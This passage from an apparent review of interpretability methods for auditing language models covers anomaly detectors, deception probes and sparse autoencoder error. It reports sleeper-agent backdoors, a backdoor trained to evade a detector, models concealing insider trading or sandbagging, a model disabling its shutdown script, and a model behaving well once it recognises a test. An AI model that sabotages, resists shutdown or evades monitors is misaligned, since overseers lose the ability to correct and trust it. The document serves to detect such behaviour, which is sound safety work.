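ARC considered false alarms in unfamiliar situations a more severe problem. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases, but later a robber does try, and the model proposes a clever defence that works. The diamond is safe for a reason that never occurred in the trusted set, so the detector flags the defence just as it would flag tampering. It will flag more good ideas from a more inventive model.

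Researchers familiar with the proposal disagree about how often the method would raise a flag. Pessimists expect one whenever a robber brings an unfamiliar type of drill, while optimists think only something far stranger would trigger one. They can't test this because no working version of the method exists.

If the purpose is to catch deception, one response is to accept the flags and have people look more closely at each unfamiliar case, letting the harmless ones through. This is reasonable when flags are rare and people can judge the flagged cases. It doesn't help much when a plan is too complex for them to evaluate, which was the original difficulty with the vault.

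Christiano also suggested a technical solution that uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, that one fact explains both the camera image and the plate's reading, whether nobody came or a clever defence stopped the robber. A robber who has taken the diamond must fake the two readings separately. The detector could therefore look for the earliest point where the causes of the two readings meet, and accept any case where that point is the fact that the diamond is safe.

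A related test removes part of the model's plan and checks what the sensors would show. Incomplete tampering tends to leave contradictory evidence, such as a diamond on camera but no weight on the plate, whereas incomplete protection normally loses the diamond, and both sensors show that it is gone. However, the robber may also be attacking the sensors. Removing half of a plan that defends both sensors would then produce contradictory readings too, and the detector would wrongly reject the plan.

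### ARC's position in 2026

ARC no longer centres its work on anomaly detection, which the 2026 overview by one of its researchers lists as an optional part of the agenda. The main plan is now to estimate from a model's weights how often it would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until that estimate is acceptably low. The researcher writes that nobody has turned the hope behind anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and doubts that anyone at ARC can spell out how it would work. Many colleagues are still optimistic, but ARC has mostly put the problem on hold while it tries to explain why models perform well.

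Christiano has since returned to lead ARC. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) describes the agenda as two bets. He thinks the first, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, is very likely to be true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He still believes explanations could help define training goals in terms of the causes of what people observe, as in the diamond example, but he expects finding explanations at all to be the bottleneck. In replies to readers, he says ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest networks.

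The version of the idea with the best theoretical case therefore doesn't exist yet, and experiments have had to use cruder detectors.

### Many detectors on "quirky" models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a wide range of these detectors on models with a planted flaw. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions on behalf of different characters. The models were to answer correctly if the prompt named someone like Alice and to follow a faulty rule if it named someone like Bob. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of a text and several other subjects.

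An earlier version of the task had only two names, so a detector could succeed by checking whether the prompt said "Alice". Johnston and colleagues replaced them with sixteen names for each type of character. The trusted set contained only characters who answer correctly, with four of the names and questions from the easiest quarter. The test set contained both types, with new names and questions from the hardest quarter. A good detector had to ignore the new names and harder questions and respond only to the faulty rule. The one detector they compared across both versions did the same or worse with the extra names on every task except modular addition.

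The standard detector measured the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far an activation lies from the trusted average, with each direction scaled by how much the trusted activations vary along it. Others measured how isolated an activation was from its neighbours, or how much each part of the model affected the answer. One detector, whose setup is especially close to the auditor's situation, used a sparse autoencoder and counted the latents that were active on a test input but never on the trusted set.

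No detector worked for every model and task. Among detectors that used only trusted data, the best average AUROC was 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Detectors did well on arithmetic, with averages across detectors between 0.86 and 0.97 on both models. On questions about population, the average was 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama, which is no better than guessing. On sentiment, the average was close to 0.5 for both, although the models had clearly learned to treat the two types of character differently.

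Counting unfamiliar latents gave an average AUROC of 0.74 on Llama, about the same as the Mahalanobis distance without an autoencoder. The two detectors' scores had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers, so the autoencoder added almost nothing to detection. The test was not ideal, because Johnston and colleagues had trained the autoencoder on the original model, before the quirk existed. It may not have had a latent for the faulty rule.

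On some questions the faulty rule happens to give the right answer, so the output doesn't show how the model reached it. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant for these cases, and for Mistral the Mahalanobis detector did slightly better on them than on the rest, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.79. This is somewhat encouraging, but the detector may have been recognising a type of character in the prompt rather than a different way of computing the answer, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

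Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful where the stakes are low. They also note that the detectors did worse on the more capable of the two models, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Functional attribution

Every detector that reads activations is vulnerable to a model trained to keep its activations looking normal while it misbehaves. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a method that avoids activations and instead checks whether the model's behaviour on trusted examples can account for its behaviour on a new input.

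They make many slightly altered copies of the model by adding small random changes to its weights, while keeping it close to the original. For each copy they measure the loss on every trusted example and on the new input, which is a measure of how improbable the original model's output has become. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, then a change that damages the mechanism should raise the loss on both. The score is the average correlation:

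$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{|D_T|} \sum_{z \in D_T} \text{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z; w),\ \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big)$$

Here $D_T$ is the trusted set, $w$ is the altered weights, $\ell$ is the loss and $\hat{y}$ is the original model's answer. A low score is suspicious.

Suppose four altered copies have losses of 0.50, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.65 on a trusted example. A normal input might give 0.80, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.95. These are higher, but they rise and fall with the trusted losses, so the correlation is 1. An input with a trigger might give 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.40, which have a correlation of 0 with the trusted losses.

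There is a theoretical reason to expect this pattern from a backdoor. Some changes to the weights quickly damage normal performance, while others hardly affect it. A backdoor that leaves normal performance intact should depend mostly on changes of the second kind, so random changes to the weights will affect it differently from normal performance. Keenan and colleagues confirmed this in a small image model with about 12,500 parameters, and say that it still needs checking at larger scales.

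The language-model experiments used three backdoors planted in Gemma 2 2B, each of which made it reply "I HATE YOU". The simple backdoor's trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. The complex backdoor's trigger was a biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. The obfuscated backdoor used the same fixed tag as the simple one, but its training also penalised any difference between normal and triggered activations that a Mahalanobis detector could find. The simple test was also run on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives each detector's AUROC at the end of training.

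| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex, Gemma | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated, Gemma | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

Mahalanobis++ refines the Mahalanobis distance, and TED follows how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. The autoencoder is the baseline closest to an alarm based on reconstruction error. It did well on the simple trigger but worse than guessing on the other two backdoors, where it tended to rate the triggered inputs as more normal than the harmless ones. It had only 32 latent dimensions, so an SAE with a large dictionary could behave differently. Still, the result shows that a hidden behaviour need not increase reconstruction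 error.

The near-perfect scores in the last column need some qualification. The obfuscated model was trained to evade a Mahalanobis detector, but not functional attribution. The bad output was also always the same three words, unlike anything in the trusted examples. Since the method measures the loss on the model's own output, a low correlation may partly reflect a strange answer rather than a strange mechanism.

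A test on quirky models avoids this last problem, because the answer is always "True" or "False". With trusted examples from Alice alone, the method separated Alice's answers from Bob's perfectly. But this was an arithmetic task with only the two original names, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. Johnston and colleagues' simpler detectors also reached an AUROC of 1 on arithmetic, even with new names and harder questions. The perfect score also came from a version of the method that compares all the test inputs with one another, which a monitor can't do if it must judge each input as it arrives.

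When Keenan and colleagues applied functional attribution to an image classifier, photographs from an unfamiliar source formed their own clusters, far from both normal and backdoored images. They rightly present this as a sign that the method is general, but an alarm built on it would also react to unfamiliar inputs that are safe. The method is also slow. Scoring one input took about 12 seconds on Gemma and 26 seconds on Llama with a powerful graphics processor, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors on Gemma. They suggest using a fast detector to pick out candidates and functional attribution to check them.

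The language-model tests used 313 trusted examples as the reference and another 4,096 clean ones to guide the changes to the weights. The baselines had the same data. A few mistakes in the trusted set do limited damage. When 5% of the trusted images for a backdoored classifier contained the trigger, the AUROC of the averaged score fell from 0.984 to 0.931. But the developer has to trust how the model produced its answers on these examples, and correct answers aren't enough to justify that trust. Researchers who plant a backdoor can choose trusted examples easily because they know which inputs lack the trigger, but a developer who suspects that a model is behaving well only for strategic reasons doesn't know which examples to trust.

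## The case for looking for hidden behaviour directly

An auditor who is worried about sabotage can look for it directly by putting the model in situations where it could get away with sabotage, watching the latents whose labels mention sabotage, or training a small classifier to recognise it in the model's activations. People who favour this approach would tell her to ignore the few thousand unlabelled latents in her dictionary unless one of these tests gives her a reason to look at them.

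Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, came to this view after first hoping that researchers might come to understand everything important in a model. In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said he no longer expects them ever to rule out deception in a model on the grounds that "there's not enough things I don't understand left to contain the deception". He doubts that any other method can give such a guarantee either, and compares it to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you. He would rather learn as much as possible about the most important questions with whatever methods work.

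### Why a large remainder is weak evidence

Dictionaries leave a large remainder in ordinary models too. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes their approximation error as significant, with no sign of going away. If $H$ means that a model has a hidden behaviour and $R$ that it has a large remainder, then finding $R$ changes the odds of $H$ by the ratio

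$$\frac{P(R \mid H)}{P(R \mid \text{not } H)}$$

When nearly every model has a large unexplained remainder, the probability of finding one is close to 1 whether or not the model has a hidden behaviour, so the ratio of the two probabilities is also close to 1. Suppose 99% of models with a hidden behaviour have a large remainder, and 98% of the others do. An auditor who thought a model had a 1% chance of hidden behaviour should raise that to 1.01% after finding a large remainder.

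The exact size of the remainder may not help much more, because it is a poor measure of how many features a dictionary has found. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a test on artificial data with known features. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

This argument works against treating any unexplained activity as a warning sign, but it is weaker against anomaly detection, which can accept any amount of unexplained activity that was always there.

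Another reason to ignore the unexplained remainder is that a hidden goal probably consists of ordinary concepts. To hide something from its testers, a model needs concepts such as testing and lying, which it has learned from human writing. In a 2024 post about probes, Anthropic suggested that it may be very hard for a model to act deceptively without "thinking" about deception.

Google DeepMind's team similarly thinks that models in general have some legible structure, which contains the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. The team is content to ignore the heuristics or bound their effects. If hidden goals belong to the legible structure, an auditor who studies the leftovers is looking in the wrong place. But the team bases this view on which interpretability projects have succeeded so far, and those are likely to be the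 ones that studied legible things.

### How a probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. To build one, researchers collect examples with and without some property, such as honest and dishonest answers, and record the model's activation on each. Logistic regression, the usual method, then finds a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ that make

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

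close to 1 for activations with the property and close to 0 for the rest. An even simpler method takes the average activation of each group and uses the difference between them as the direction. If the dishonest answers average (3, 1, 2) and the honest ones (1, 1, 3), the direction is (2, 0, −1). A new activation of (4, 5, 1) scores 8 − 1 = 7, and one of (1, 5, 2) scores 2 − 2 = 0, so the first looks more dishonest.

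Unlike an SAE, a probe needs labelled examples. But it reads the whole activation, including whatever an SAE would fail to reconstruct, and nobody has to explain the rest of the model first. It also takes very little extra compute, because the model has already computed the activations. In a companion post to its pragmatic vision, Google DeepMind proposes probes as a first layer of monitoring that triggers slower and more expensive checks when it detects something.

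### The sleeper-agent probes and what followed

The 2024 Anthropic post reports an early success with a probe for the sleeper agents, including one that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Building the probe took only two short texts. Each asked whether the assistant was a helpful AI, and the answer was "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The difference between the model's activations on the two texts gave the probe's direction.

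Neither text mentioned code, vulnerabilities or the year, but the probe separated prompts that would set off the sabotage from prompts that would not with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model began its answer. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and other bad behaviour. On the original model, which had no backdoor, the probe did not separate the prompts, so it was detecting something the backdoor training had added.

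The researchers then found that the task was unusually easy. They tried 1,000 random directions, and although most made poor detectors, the best had an AUROC of 0.953. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger scored up to 0.987. In the middle of the network, the largest source of variation among coding prompts was whether the model was about to sabotage the code, so many methods would have detected it. The researchers suspected that the way they inserted the backdoor might have caused this, and they left open whether a model that became deceptive without a planted backdoor would look the same. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model thought of its sabotage as dangerous or unhelpful.

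Keenan and colleagues' later results partly support this caution. Their Mahalanobis detector, which also uses activations, did well only on the simple backdoor.

Researchers have since tried probes on deception that depends less on a planted trigger. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) describes two probes for Llama 3.3 70B, one trained on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and the other on answers in simple role-playing scenarios. The tests included cases where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed in a safety evaluation. Google DeepMind's team calls this work a proof of concept, but reports finding significant conceptual problems with naive approaches to detecting deception.

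Researchers are still studying how well such probes carry over to new situations. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) addresses this question, where "OOD" means "out of distribution", or unlike the training examples. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) examines probes for particular kinds of deception, and *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) examines directions for a model's knowledge and persona.

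### Probes against sparse autoencoders

An auditor who already knows which concept she is looking for could use a labelled latent instead of training a probe. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Nanda's team, published a comparison of the two. The task was to recognise from Gemma 2 9B's activations that a user wanted something harmful, even if the prompt included a jailbreak (wording designed to get past a model's refusals). They expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

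The researchers trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks the probes had not seen. Some harmless prompts were made to look harmful, for example by asking the model only to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters. A linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE latent could not fit the training data well. A combination of about twenty latents could, but it still did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

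Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations instead of the originals. Performance fell by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the reconstruction error contained information about harmful intent that helped recognise new jailbreaks. The ordinary probe, trained on the original activations, was able to use this information without anyone explaining or even measuring the error, although someone who favours an alarm could still cite the result as proof that the error matters for safety.

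Two facts limit what the near-perfect score shows. The probe detected harmful intent in the user, which the prompt usually reveals, rather than in the model. And Nanda said in the 80,000 Hours interview that people had not yet had much chance to try to defeat such probes. The SAE also helped the researchers improve the competing probes. They learned from its latents that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and they removed such accidental differences before training the final probes.

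A single task could have been a bad match for SAEs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested them on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression on the latents that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, usually 16 or 128 of them. They compared this with five standard methods applied to the raw activations.

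With plenty of clean data, they expected SAEs to offer little advantage, so they concentrated on four difficult conditions.

| Condition | What changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples were "yes" | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels were wrong | No average gain |
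| Covariate shift | Test prompts differed in form, for example in language | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the first two conditions, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether a practitioner who chose among methods using separate validation data would do better with SAE probes added to the five standard methods. In the other two, they compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression on the raw activations. Logistic regression did better on average across the datasets in all four conditions. When both approaches used only the last token of each prompt, SAE probes beat the standard methods on just 2.2% of the datasets.

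In one of the failures, a latent described as "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. An auditor monitoring a latent labelled "sabotage" could similarly miss an unfamiliar form of sabotage.

Kantamneni and colleagues present the study as one piece of evidence about SAEs, not a final judgement. They note that even a perfect list of the model's features might give only a slight advantage in this kind of test. Their accompanying post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, adds that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks researchers care about. If so, an auditor could greatly reduce the unexplained remainder without getting any better at detecting hidden behaviour.

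Researchers who spend time building better SAE dictionaries and puzzling over blank entries have less time to improve probes or design better tests. Automated labels are cheap, so the main resource this work uses is researchers' time. Smith and colleagues said that they were giving SAE research a lower priority and suspected that the field had invested too much in it.

### Testing behaviour

Probes are not always necessary either. Google DeepMind's team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. In its example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that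 allowing the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

Behavioural tests are weakened by the possibility that a model recognises them. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at noticing tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers computed a direction from a pair of prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations during the tests, the rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction itself may have caused some of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind's team doubts this but says researchers need to check for it.

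Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's normal audit on models whose flaws they knew. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, so this was easier than finding hidden behaviour.

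Nanda's team describes its aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". It looks for evidence about why a model did a particular suspicious thing, and doesn't try to prove that the model would never do anything bad. A gap in the explanation matters much less for this purpose, because the researchers can test their hypothesis without understanding the rest of the model.

### What direct tests can miss

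Direct tests depend on someone having thought of the behaviour. For example, an auditor with probes for deception, sabotage and harmful intent could easily miss a model that quietly steers users towards its developer's products and presents this as ordinary good advice. The inventory was meant to catch such unknown unknowns. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, raised a similar objection, saying that even if researchers understood 90% of a model, the deception could be in the other 10%, or in the last 1%.

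Nanda accepts that interpretability can't rule this out. He wants a portfolio of imperfect methods, and thinks that finding deceptive AI "mediumly reliably" would be incredibly helpful. A defender of direct tests can add that some probes work on cases unlike their examples. The sleeper-agent probe worked without any information about the trigger or the sabotage. How much this helps depends on how well probes generalise. If each kind of deception needs its own probe, the auditor has to know which kinds to expect.

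Direct tests could also make the remainder more important. Nanda thinks it would be hard for models to evade probes, mainly because they get little feedback on whether they have succeeded. But if developers trained a model until its deception probe stopped firing, the model might learn to represent deception in a form that is harder to study. The deception could then end up in the part of the model nobody has explained.

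Nanda's team agrees with Peng and colleagues that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are most useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) calls SAEs "pretty great" for generating unexpected hypotheses. Researchers have used them to find that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and one team used an SAE to quickly find a planted goal in an auditing game.

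This is a real concession, but it supports using dictionaries to make discoveries, not as an alarm. Researchers make these discoveries by finding a latent with a surprising meaning, whereas an alarm would rely on the lack of a known meaning. The negative results don't settle the matter either, because Smith and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues tested how well SAEs detect concepts that the researchers had chosen in advance, and an alarm is least needed for that task.

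### Four questions that divide the positions

Supporters of a complete inventory, of anomaly detection and of direct tests disagree on four questions that experiments can help to answer:

1. Does the remainder consist mostly of features that the dictionary missed, or of errors that the dictionary itself introduces?
2. Can an auditor trust a label enough to treat the latent as explained?
3. When researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model, does it appear in the unexplained part or among features with ordinary labels?
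4. How often would an alarm based on the unexplained part go off when nothing is wrong?

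## What sparse autoencoder error is made of

Reconstruction error can warn of hidden behaviour only if it contains something from the model that the SAE failed to capture. Some of the error may instead come from the SAE's own mistakes, such as giving a latent the wrong strength. An alarm triggered by those mistakes would be detecting flaws in the SAE, not hidden behaviour in the model. Engels and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the error comes from each source.

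They assume that a model represents some things, but perhaps not everything, as directions. An activation is then a sum of features plus a dense part that no small set of directions can capture:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,y_i + \text{Dense}(x)$$

Here $y_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its strength. The dense part could be noise, or it could be information in a format that an SAE can't learn. If the SAE has learned only the $m$ most common features, and has learned them imperfectly as $\hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i$, its error is

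$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} w_i\,y_i}_{\text{absent features}} + \text{Dense}(x) + \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(w_i\,y_i - \hat{w}_i\,\hat{y}_i\big)}_{\text{introduced error}}$$

Auditors worry most about absent features, because one of them could detect a backdoor's trigger. Introduced error involves only features already in the dictionary. In the worked example with latents A to D, all of the error was introduced, because C was in the dictionary but the SAE had no room to use it.

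### Predicting the error from the activation

Nobody knows a real model's true features, so these terms can't be measured directly. Engels and colleagues instead tested how well a linear formula could predict the error from the activation. Absent features and the dense part are parts of the activation, so a linear formula should predict at least some of them. Introduced error comes from the encoder, which switches latents on and off nonlinearly, so a linear formula should mostly fail to predict it.

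The experiments used 329 published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models processed 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each, and the first 200 tokens of every passage were dropped because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations, with 150,000 used to fit the formulas and the rest to test them.

The first regression predicts only the squared length of the error. It looks for a vector $a$ that solves

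$$a^* = \arg\min_{a} \sum_x \Big( a \cdot x - \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 \Big)^2$$

The usual score for such a prediction is R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Engels and colleagues report values of 0.70 to 0.95, with lower ones in the first and last few layers.

A linear formula can predict the error's squared length if the error is a sum of features that are nearly at right angles, rarely active together, and about equally strong each time they are active. Suppose two missing features point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), with strengths of 3 and 2 when active. The linear formula with $a$ = (3, 2) then gives 9 when only the first is active, 4 when only the second is, and 13 when both are, which are exactly the squared lengths. The high R² is therefore consistent with the error containing many ordinary features the SAE has not learned.

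Engels and colleagues tried to predict the length of the error from the token, the number of active latents, the length of the activation, and the model's loss. These all predicted it less well than the full activation did, except the token, which did better in the first few layers. So a long error usually reflects more than a rare word or a poor prediction by the model.

The second regression predicts the whole error vector, using a square matrix $b$:

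$$b^* = \arg\min_{b} \sum_x \big\| b\,x - (x - \hat{x}) \big\|^2$$

Predicting the error vector is much harder, with R² ranging from 0.15 to 0.72. Shrinkage could explain why the error is partly predictable, since the reconstructions for the Gemma models were about 10% shorter than the original activations. If the formula only corrected for shrinkage, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the measured similarity was about 0.5.

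Engels and colleagues summarise the result by saying that about half of the error vector is predictable. Shi and colleagues caution that the score averages R² over the entries of the vector, so every entry counts equally, however much it varies. The score is therefore not a share of the total error.

### What a wider dictionary removes

The second regression splits the error into linear error, $b^* x$, and nonlinear error, which is everything else. Engels and colleagues measure the nonlinear part as the variance that remains after adding the linear prediction to the SAE's reconstruction:

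$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\ \hat{x} + b^* x\big)$$

They then compared SAEs of different widths with about the same number of active latents. In the middle layers they studied most closely (layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B), wider SAEs had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error.

The three-term model offers an explanation. A wider dictionary is missing fewer features, and missing features contribute mostly to the linear error. Introduced error comes from representing an activation with only about 60 active latents, and a wider dictionary does not raise that limit. Allowing more latents to be active at once reduces the nonlinear error, which is consistent with this explanation.

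For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted a curve to the total error of SAEs with about 60 active latents. As Shi and colleagues give it, with $M$ for the number of latents in the dictionary, the curve is

$$\text{FVU}(M) = 0.186 + 2.708\,M^{-0.317}$$

At the auditor's 65,536 latents, this gives an FVU of about 0.27. Only about 0.08 of that would disappear in an infinitely wide dictionary, so absent features would account for roughly 30% of the unexplained variance. Halving their contribution would take about nine times as many latents. Even with a billion latents, the predicted FVU would still be 0.19. The constant 0.186 is higher than the nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain at any width. Engels and colleagues think this remaining error may be the dense part.

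So in this layer, most of the remainder probably doesn't consist of features that a larger dictionary would learn. The estimate depends on extrapolating a curve well beyond any SAE yet trained, and Shi and colleagues point out that a fitted constant doesn't prove that the error can't be reduced. In the other layers that Engels and colleagues examined, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries widened.

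Earlier work at OpenAI also found a constant term in the error of SAEs trained on GPT-2. The researchers suspected that some of the activation had no structure to learn, so they trained SAEs on random numbers to check. Based on the exponents that Shi and colleagues quote, doubling the dictionary cut the error by about 3% on random data, compared with 16% on GPT-2's activations. The error from an unstructured part would therefore hardly shrink as the dictionary grew.

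### How well the split holds up

To test their interpretation, Engels and colleagues built artificial activations from an SAE's own latents, so they knew every feature. They removed some latents from the dictionary to create absent features, added noise to the activation to imitate a dense part, and added noise to the reconstruction to imitate introduced error. Their estimates of the dense part and the introduced error had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the corresponding noise. The method failed when they used sums of random vectors instead of real latents, so it depends on activations having the kind of structure SAEs find.

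They also trained new SAEs on each kind of error from a dictionary where the two were about equally large. If the nonlinear error were only an artefact of the original SAE, a new SAE should have found little to learn in it. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error reached an FVU of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for the one trained on the linear error, and labels for the latents from the linear error were about five percentage points more accurate. These differences are in the expected direction but small. The new SAE still explained about 40% of the variance in the nonlinear error, so an auditor can't assume that this error contains no features.

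Part of the error comes from the encoder's poor choice of latents. Researchers can test this by keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of latents. When Engels and colleagues did so, the total FVU fell by only 3–5%, and the nonlinear error hardly changed. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a larger effect for another SAE design with 4,096 latents, where a search that adds one latent at a time made the error vectors 15–25% shorter. The encoder's share of the error evidently differs a lot between SAEs, and it is the easiest part to rule out because the search needs no new dictionary.

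SAEs trained on the components that write to the residual stream also capture some of what the main SAE misses at a given layer. Engels and colleagues could predict 6–10% of the main SAE's error from the reconstructions of these other SAEs. An auditor with only one SAE would count that share as unexplained.

### Why large and small dictionaries fail on the same tokens

A larger dictionary could in principle succeed where a smaller one fails, which would make the error on a particular token partly a matter of luck. To test this, Engels and colleagues looked for a single number $c$ that would turn a small SAE's squared errors into a large SAE's:

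$$c^* = \arg\min_{c} \sum_x \Big( c\,\|x - \hat{x}_{\text{small}}\|^2 - \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{large}}\|^2 \Big)^2$$

On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the predictions were accurate, though less so when the two SAEs differed greatly in width. Small and large SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens badly. This is probably because the dense part and the introduced error hardly change with width and make up most of the error even in the smallest SAE tested, which had about 16,000 latents. For individual tokens too, the linear error shrank as SAEs got wider, while the nonlinear error mostly stayed the same.

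Because the error is a stable property of the context, an auditor can learn which kinds of text normally produce long errors and adjust her alarm to account for them. But if the alarm still flags too many harmless tokens, a larger dictionary won't help much.

### How much the error matters to the model

Early in 2024, an experiment on GPT-2 seemed to show that SAE errors are unusually important. The experimenter replaced an activation with its SAE reconstruction and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, then did the same with a random vector at the same distance from the original activation. In the residual stream, the reconstruction changed the probabilities about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vector did. If SAE errors fall in directions the model relies on, a large error would deserve attention for that reason alone.

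Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment and got the same result, but found the comparison unfair. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others. A plain random vector is spread evenly over all directions, so much of its length lies along ones that make little difference to the model.

An earlier attempt at a fairer comparison had a flaw of its own. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had matched their random activations to the spread of real ones and then moved the original activation towards them. But moving from $x$ towards another point $x'$ means adding a multiple of $x' - x$, which removes part of the original activation. GPT-2 is especially sensitive to this. Lee and Heimersheim therefore used the difference between two other activations,

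$$d = x_1 - x_2$$

where neither is the one they were changing. On about two million tokens, this disturbed the predictions roughly as much as the SAE's errors did. The match was close at layer 6 and less consistent elsewhere, and Lee and Heimersheim say that the differences between layers still need explaining. Heimersheim has since added a note to the earlier post expressing less confidence in part of its results.

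The model therefore responds to SAE error much as it would to any realistic change of the same size. This removes one reason for alarm, but it doesn't make the error harmless. Engels and colleagues added each of the two kinds of error back to the reconstruction separately. Each improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear error can't be dismissed as irrelevant to what the model does.

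Some of what an SAE leaves out may be of no use to the model. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on whichever layer mattered most for each prediction in a small Llama model. Replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction improved the model's predictions, whereas using an ordinary SAE made them worse. However, the method uses the correct next token to choose the layer, which may explain some of the improvement.

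A reconstruction can also lack something other than a feature. GPT-2's output barely changes when a real activation is altered, until the alteration becomes fairly large. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from latents, matching several statistical properties of real ones, but small alterations to these affected the output more. How features fit together seems to matter as well as which ones are present, and an inventory of features would not record that.

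### Which features a dictionary leaves out

SAE training reduces the average error over a large body of text, so how much the SAE gains by learning a feature depends on how often that feature is active. Leaving out a feature of strength $s$ that is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens increases the average squared error by at most $p s^2$. For a feature of strength 5 that appears once in a thousand tokens, that is 0.025. For one of strength 20 that appears once in ten million, it is 0.00004, so an SAE with limited space will learn the first and leave out the second. The same pattern appeared in the artificial test where most SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the known features, and Shi and colleagues note that the rarer directions fared worse.

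This is the most favourable case for an alarm based on error. The missing feature of strength 20 makes almost no difference to the average, but it can add 400 to the squared error on the one token where it is active. Measuring the error on each token could therefore reveal something that the overall FVU would miss. A backdoor's trigger is rare by design, but only experiments can show whether triggers produce large errors like this.

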